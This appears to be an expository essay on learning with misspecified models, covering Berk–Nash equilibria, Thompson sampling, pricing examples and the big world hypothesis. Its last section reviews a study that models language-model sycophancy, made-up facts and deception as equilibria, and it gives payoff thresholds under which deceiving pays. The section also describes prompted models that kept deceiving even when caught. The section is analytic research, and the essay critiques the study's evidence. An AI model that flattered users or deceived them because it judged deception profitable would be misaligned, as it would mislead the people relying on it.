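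Levy also argues that resource rationality replaces the Bayesian question of whether people's beliefs fit the evidence with the question of how well people use their minds to reach their goals. A quick guess about a tower may be a sensible use of time but still a badly supported belief. Levy would keep the Bayesian standard, at least as a measure of the best possible performance and for activities such as science. Researchers can still use resource rationality to explain behaviour, as long as they don't treat the explanation as proof that the resulting beliefs are justified.

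### When moving closer to the ideal makes things worse

A learner that can't correct all its faults may do worse by correcting only some, because faults can cancel out. Suppose a learner counts the same piece of evidence twice, as naive Bayes does with copied attributes, and also uses a learning rate of one half. With even prior odds and evidence that favours a hypothesis by 3 to 1, the learner reaches the correct probability of 75 per cent. If it raises the learning rate to one but still counts the evidence twice, it reaches odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

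In economics, the problem of the second best is that if one condition for an ideal result can't hold, meeting the others may make the result worse. The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo applies this idea to belief and argues that rules for a perfect reasoner may be bad advice for a fallible one.

Julia Staffel defends a more hopeful view in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), arguing that people benefit from becoming more coherent if they do it in the right way. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.8 and no rain a probability of 0.6. These should sum to 1. Lowering both by 0.2 makes the beliefs more accurate whatever the weather, reducing the total squared error from 0.40 to 0.32 if it rains and from 0.80 to 0.72 if it doesn't. Lowering both by only 0.1 would also help. But lowering only the probability of rain, from 0.8 to 0.4, also makes the beliefs coherent and raises the error to 0.72 if it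 rains.

*Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* (Eissa, Gold and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 201 people judged which of two jars a sample of balls came from. In one condition, 20 per cent of the balls in one jar had the rare colour, compared with 10 per cent in the other, so a rare ball was nearly six times as strong evidence as a common one. For a sample of five balls, the best strategy is to choose the jar with more rare balls if the sample contains at least one, and the other jar if it contains none. This strategy is right 63 per cent of the time and requires no arithmetic.

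Someone who adds up the evidence as a Bayesian would, but gives both colours equal weight, is right only 52 per cent of the time. With ten balls, the best rule is instead to look for at least two rare balls. It is right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the simple rule of looking for a single rare ball.

Eissa and colleagues found that some participants weighed the evidence in a Bayesian way but with the wrong weights, while others used simple rules. The Bayesian group tended to make more systematic errors than the group using simple rules, but their choices were less erratic.

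## What happens when an agent acts on a wrong model?

An agent that acts on its model partly chooses its own data, so its beliefs can change which parameter fits best. This doesn't happen to a gambler who only watches coin tosses, because the gambler has no influence on them. But a shop that charges a high price learns how many people buy at that price and much less about how many would buy at a low one. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) describes a closed loop in which an agent's beliefs determine its actions, its actions determine what it observes, and its observations change its beliefs. If the model is wrong, the loop can keep the agent repeating a bad action or make it switch between two actions forever, but sometimes it does no harm.

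### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses an action $x$ and sees an outcome $y$. The true distribution of outcomes is $Q(y\mid x)$, and the agent's model offers the distributions $Q_\theta(y\mid x)$, one for each value of $\theta$. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the share of the time that the agent takes action $x$. Frequent actions produce more of the data, so they count for more in deciding which parameter fits best:

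$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x\sigma(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, call a strategy $\sigma$ a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief $\mu$ over the parameters gives all its probability to those that minimise $K(\sigma,\theta)$, and every action with $\sigma(x)>0$ has the highest expected payoff under $\mu$. The agent then acts optimally on the wrong model that best fits the data its own actions produce. A Nash equilibrium has the same optimality condition but requires correct beliefs.

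Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of actions and outcomes are finite and the model doesn't firmly rule out things that can happen, but in some cases the only equilibrium requires the agent to randomise. The definition also covers several agents, because each agent's true distribution of outcomes can depend on what the others do.

Zhu and Han prove that an equilibrium exists for problems in which today's action also changes tomorrow's situation, provided that the long-run frequency of each situation is well defined under every policy. Finding the equilibrium is harder, because a tiny change in belief can change which action is best. They smooth out these jumps by giving the agent a small bonus for randomizing its actions.

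### A seller who can't settle on a price

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the definition with a seller who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 42 − 4 × price, which is 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10. Sales vary randomly around this average with a standard deviation of 1. With no production costs, the low price earns 68 on average and the high price earns 20. The seller correctly believes that demand is a straight line, but considers only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5, which excludes the true values.

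With normal noise of this size, the KL divergence at each price is half the squared error in predicted sales. The best fit therefore depends on the prices the seller has charged:

| Prices charged so far | Best-fitting demand | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | for example, 37 − 3.5 × price | 60 | 20 |
| 2 in 35 periods out of 36 | 40 − 3.33 × price | 66.7 | 66.7 |

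A seller who always charges 2 predicts sales at that price perfectly, but comes to believe that 10 would earn more. After charging 10 for long enough, the seller comes to believe the opposite. Several lines fit the sales data at 10 equally well, but on all of them 2 earns more than 10. So no single price is an equilibrium. The economist Yaw Nyarko reached the same conclusion about a similar seller in 1991.

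The only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. When the low price is this common, the best-fitting intercept is 40, and the best-fitting slope is

$$b=\frac{380-368\,\sigma(2)}{100-96\,\sigma(2)}$$

The two prices look equally good when the intercept is 12 times the slope, so $b$ must be 10/3, which gives $\sigma(2)=35/36$.

A seller can end up near these proportions without randomising. If the share of low prices rises above 35/36, the estimated slope falls below 10/3 and the seller tries 10. Poor sales at 10 raise the estimate again, and the seller goes back to 2. In the long run, the estimated slope settles down, but the seller keeps cycling between charging 2 for roughly 35 periods and charging 10 once.

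The cycle reduces revenue by only about 2 per cent, because the seller rarely charges the bad price. The seller also can't detect the mistake from average revenue. The seller expects to earn 66.7 per period on average and earns exactly that, because the best-fitting slope makes the errors in predicted revenue cancel out across the two prices. Checking each price separately would expose the mistake. At a price of 10, the seller expects to sell 6.7 units but sells about 2, a difference of almost five standard deviations.

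### Mistakes that experience doesn't correct

An agent with a correct model can also hold false beliefs indefinitely if it never takes the actions that would correct them. Someone who wrongly thinks a restaurant is bad, for example, may never go there and find out otherwise. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. A single visit could correct the belief, but an agent with a wrong model can keep trying every action and still not learn the truth.

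In Esponda and Pouzo's example, an instructor praises or criticises students after each performance. Performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so feedback has no effect on them. The instructor doesn't know about regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, and attributes every change between performances to the feedback. Students tend to do better after criticism because it follows a below-average performance, and worse after praise because it follows an above-average one.

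The instructor also dislikes giving dishonest feedback, and dislikes it more the bigger the lie. If this dislike is about 1.8 times the performance's distance from the mean, then in equilibrium the instructor criticises every performance less than one standard deviation above the mean. That is 84 per cent of performances, whereas an honest instructor would criticise 50 per cent. The instructor believes that criticism improves the next performance by 0.29 standard deviations and that praise worsens it by 1.53. These are the average changes in the instructor's records, so data from more students will only confirm them. An instructor whose model allowed for regression to the mean would learn from the same records that feedback has no effect.

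Some wrong models still lead to the right action. Suppose a worker's income equals hours of effort plus some luck, the tax on an income of $z$ is $z^2/200$, and working $x$ hours feels as bad as losing $x^2/200$. The best choice is to work 50 hours. A worker who confuses the average tax rate with the rate on the next unit of income works 67 hours, because the average rate is lower, and ends up about 11 per cent worse off. A worker who fits a straight line to the curved tax schedule also has a wrong model, but still chooses 50 hours, because the line has the right slope at the worker's usual income and only the slope affects the choice of hours.

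### Do beliefs and actions converge?

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that payoffs vary slightly at random, so that the agent's choices change smoothly with its beliefs. This result doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle. Their proof that an agent can reach a given equilibrium requires that the agent starts with a suitable prior, that it may make small mistakes that fade with time, and that all the best-fitting parameters make the same predictions about the actions it takes.

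*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what can happen to an agent that uses Thompson sampling, a common method in online pricing and advertising. In each period, the agent draws one model at random from its posterior and acts as if that model were true. It sometimes draws a model it considers unlikely, so it experiments without extra planning.

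Suppose a seller has two models of demand, 36 − 3 × price and 24 − 3 × price. The best price is 6 under the optimistic model and 4 under the pessimistic one. Both models have the wrong slope, and the long-run result depends on whether they overstate or understate how much sales fall as the price rises. The table compares the models' predictions with sales under two possible true demands, 25 − 2 × price and 35 − 4 × price.

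| Price | Optimistic prediction | Pessimistic prediction | Sales if the true slope is 2 | Sales if the true slope is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 17 | 19 |

If the true slope is 2, each model is closer to the truth than the other at its own optimal price. Charging 6 therefore produces evidence for the optimistic model, and charging 4 produces evidence for the pessimistic one. Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming. Early chance events determine which model the seller eventually becomes certain of, and the seller then charges that model's price forever. The price of 6 earns 78 per period and the price of 4 earns 68, so a seller who settles on 4 earns 10 less in every period from then on. Thompson sampling doesn't prevent this, because the seller stops experimenting as it becomes certain.

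If the true slope is 4, each model is more accurate than the other at the price that is optimal under the other model. In this self-defeating case, the seller's beliefs never converge. If random variation in sales has a standard deviation of 1, one period's sales change the log odds between the models by 12 on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 160,000. The seller is therefore usually almost certain of one model, but keeps changing which one. The evidence from the two prices is equally strong and favors opposite models, so in the long run the seller charges each price half the time. Average revenue is 71, compared with 76 from always charging a price of 4.

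In a third case, one model fits better at both prices. The seller then becomes certain of that model, which is good for revenue only if the price that is optimal under the model is the better of the two.

This example of the self-defeating case has a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the seller charges each price half the time and considers the two models equally likely. Dai and colleagues nevertheless place the self-defeating case outside the Berk–Nash framework, because the seller's beliefs have no resting point. The Thompson sampler also charges each price half the time, but it doesn't keep considering the models equally likely, because one period's sales are usually enough to shift its belief. An equilibrium can therefore describe an agent's long-run actions correctly even when it is a poor description of the agent's beliefs.

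The classification is complete only for two models and two actions. For more than two models, Dai and colleagues give conditions under which beliefs keep moving among all of them. They expect learners with many models to usually eliminate all but one or a few, because these conditions become harder to meet as the number of models grows.

### When do wrong models survive competition?

Correct models don't always replace wrong ones, even when people copy whoever earns more. In 2023, Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani studied this kind of selection for people who make decisions alone. In their framework, people with different wrong models arrive in each period and learn from their predecessors' data. By the earlier argument about regret, someone with correct beliefs earns at least as much on average as someone with a wrong model. But the two can earn the same, as with the straight-line tax model,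 and someone with a wrong model can even earn more than someone who has a correct model but stopped experimenting too soon.

In games, people with a wrong model can earn more than people with a correct one, because the wrong model changes how others behave. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies populations in which people with two different models meet in pairs, learn from the results and earn real payoffs. A model is stable against a rival if its followers earn at least as much as the rival's whenever the rival is rare. He and Libgober find that a correct model can fail this test, for example against a wrong model that resembles an illusion of control, in which people think the result depends only on their own actions.

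For example, suppose two firms share a market where the price is 12 minus their total output, production costs nothing, and each firm can see what kind of rival it faces. If both understand the market, each produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose a few firms believe that the price is $(A-q)/2$, where $q$ is their own output and $A$ is a number they estimate from experience. Such a firm produces $A/2$, which is 6 when $A=12$. A rival that understands the market responds by cutting its own output to 3, which makes the price 3. The wrong model predicts exactly this price, so the firm keeps producing 6. It earns 18, more than the 16 that each firm earns when both understand the market, so its model spreads.

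A firm with a wrong model still benefits from being able to learn. If demand grows so that the price is 24 minus total output, the firm learns that $A=24$, produces 12 and earns 72, while informed firms competing with each other earn 64 each. A firm whose fixed false belief makes it always produce 6 would earn only 54. He and Libgober show that, under certain conditions, only wrong models that allow learning can invade a population with correct beliefs.

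A model's success can also depend on how common it is. If every firm in the smaller market used the wrong model, they would estimate $A$ at 9.6, produce 4.8 units each and earn about 11.5. A newcomer who understood the market would earn about 13, so neither model would drive out the other. He and Libgober describe the opposite pattern, in which followers of a wrong model do worse against every kind of opponent while they are rare, but do better on average once they are common. They then mostly meet each other, so they see different data and can form beliefs that lead to more profitable behaviour.

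### Must a small agent have a wrong model?

Wrong models may be unavoidable, because an agent is part of its world. The world contains everything in the agent and more, so the agent can't hold a complete model of it. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the name "big world hypothesis" for the idea that the world is larger than the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version.

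The world can be modelled as an unlimited computer that updates each small region by the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite pattern in this world that takes in inputs, changes its internal state and produces outputs. The size of its internal state limits its memory and computation. A larger agent can remember more, but it is still finite in an infinite world.

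Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning. This result depends on the goal they give the agent, which they call interactivity. This goal rewards behaviour that becomes more complex while staying predictable from past experience. In practice, they measure interactivity by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that has stopped learning. An agent with this goal has to look for new things to learn, which an agent with another goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, may not need to do.

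The size argument proves that an agent's knowledge is incomplete, but an incomplete model doesn't have to be misspecified. It can give the right probabilities for the data the agent receives while leaving out almost everything else. In the Game of Life, three black cells in a row form a pattern called a blinker, which alternates between horizontal and vertical. If an agent's only input is the colour of one cell that changes as the blinker alternates, it can predict that input perfectly with one bit of memory, even though the grid is infinite.

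Whether the parts missing from a model matter depends on the patterns they leave in the data. Suppose a slot machine has two hidden settings, and each round it pays 1 with a chance of 80 per cent under one setting and 20 per cent under the other. If the machine picks its setting at random before every round, a player who knows nothing about the settings can still use a correct model, in which every round pays with an independent chance of 50 per cent. If the machine instead keeps its setting from one round to the next 90 per cent of the time, this simple model is misspecified, because payouts tend to come in runs.

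Even then, the player may lose nothing. If a round costs 0.25, every round is worth playing, because the chance of a payout never falls below about 28 per cent, even after a long run of failures. If a round costs 0.40, the player with the simple model still plays every round and gains 0.10 per round on average. A player who watches every round but plays only after a payout gains 0.122. This strategy needs one bit of memory, so the first player gains less because of a poor choice of model, not a lack of capacity.

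*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes between not knowing which model in a set is right and fearing that none of them is. An agent that knows it is small has good reason to fear that none of its models is right, but it can't conclude from its size alone that its model will lead to bad decisions.

The argument is stronger when the world contains other agents that respond to the agent's actions, because a larger rival could learn where the agent's model fails and exploit those failures. But this depends on which other agents are present and what they want, and the formal results about size don't cover either question.

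### Sycophancy and deception in language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use Berk–Nash equilibrium to explain why language models flatter users, make things up and deceive. They argue that these behaviours are the best actions under a wrong model of the world, rather than random errors.

Their account of sycophancy has an assistant that hears a user say something false and either agrees or corrects the user. The user rewards agreement with probability $p_S$ and honesty with probability $p_H$. The assistant's model has a single parameter $\theta$. It assumes that agreement earns a reward with probability $\theta$ and honesty with probability $1-\theta$, so it can't represent a user who likes both. If the assistant agrees a fraction $\pi$ of the time, the best-fitting parameter is

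$$\theta^*=\pi p_S+(1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

and the assistant agrees whenever this is above one half.

Suppose the user rewards agreement with probability $p_S=0.6$ and honesty with probability $p_H=0.8$, but the assistant assumes that these probabilities are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$. An assistant that always agrees learns that $\theta=0.6$, concludes that honesty would be rewarded only 40 per cent of the time, and goes on agreeing. An assistant that always corrects the user learns that $\theta=0.2$ and stays honest. Both habits are equilibria, although honesty is rewarded more often. If instead $p_S=0.2$ and $p_H=0.4$, each action makes the other look better, and the assistant alternates between them. In this model, honesty is the only lasting behaviour when $p_H$ is above one half and $p_S$ is below it. An assistant that knew both probabilities would be honest whenever $p_H$ was larger than $p_S$.

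The account of made-up facts uses the same equations, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement. The account of deception instead gives the agent a choice between being honest, which earns 10, and deceiving, which earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if the agent gets caught. Deception has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of getting caught is below 45 per cent. An agent whose prior rules out any chance above 10 per cent will keep deceiving however often it gets caught, like the earlier gambler whose prior excluded the coin's true bias.

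Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, without training any of them. In the sycophancy experiment, the model received a false statement from a user, such as that the earth is flat, and chose to agree with it or correct it. A program then gave a reward at random, using one of 100 combinations of $p_S$ and $p_H$. The researchers prompted the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and showed it its last ten choices and rewards. Each run lasted 50 rounds, with ten runs per combination.

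The results largely matched the predictions. The models were almost always honest when only honesty had a high chance of reward, and nearly always agreed when only agreement did. When both chances were high, different runs ended in different habits. The models switched most often when both chances were low.

However, a learner with a correct model could produce much the same pattern. Such a learner might track the rewards for each action separately, assume a 50 per cent chance of reward for any action it hasn't taken in the last ten rounds, and always pick the action that looks better. If both chances are above one half, it usually stays with whichever action it tried first and never discovers whether the other is better. If both are below one half, it gives up on each action in turn, and it forgets old failures after ten rounds. If only one is above one half, it finds that action and stays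 with it. This learner behaves as it does because it explores too little and has a short memory, not because it confuses honesty with disagreeableness.

Xu and colleagues compare their theory mainly with an agent that already knows both probabilities. Their results are evidence against that alternative but don't rule out the forgetful learner. They also say that training has taught language models to equate satisfaction with agreement, but they didn't measure whether the tested models did this.

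A better test would use a history for which the explanations predict different actions. Suppose the model has agreed eight times and received six rewards, and has corrected the user twice and received two. A learner using the one-parameter model counts six of the ten results in favour of agreement, so it sets $\theta$ to 0.6 and agrees. A learner that tracks the actions separately sees success rates of 75 and 100 per cent, and corrects the user. Researchers could also ask the model to estimate the probability of each reward, or replace "agree" and "correct" with meaningless labels. A pattern that persisted with meaningless labels would be hard to attribute to beliefs about what users like.

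The deception experiment gives weaker evidence, because the researchers put the beliefs into the prompt. They told the "overconfident" models that the risk of getting caught was below 10 per cent and that they should "rarely update this belief, even after failures". These models deceived almost every time, even when they were always caught. The researchers told the "pessimistic" models that the risk was above 90 per cent and that safety was their highest priority, which changed the models' goal as well as their beliefs. These models almost never deceived. Both results show that the models follow instructions, but not that trained models hold such beliefs unprompted.

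Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems that cannot believe deception is safe. In their theory, this works whatever the true risk is, but it still depends on the payoffs. If successful deception earned 10,000 instead of 100, it would be worth trying unless the chance of getting caught was above about 99 per cent, so an agent that believed the chance was 90 per cent would deceive.
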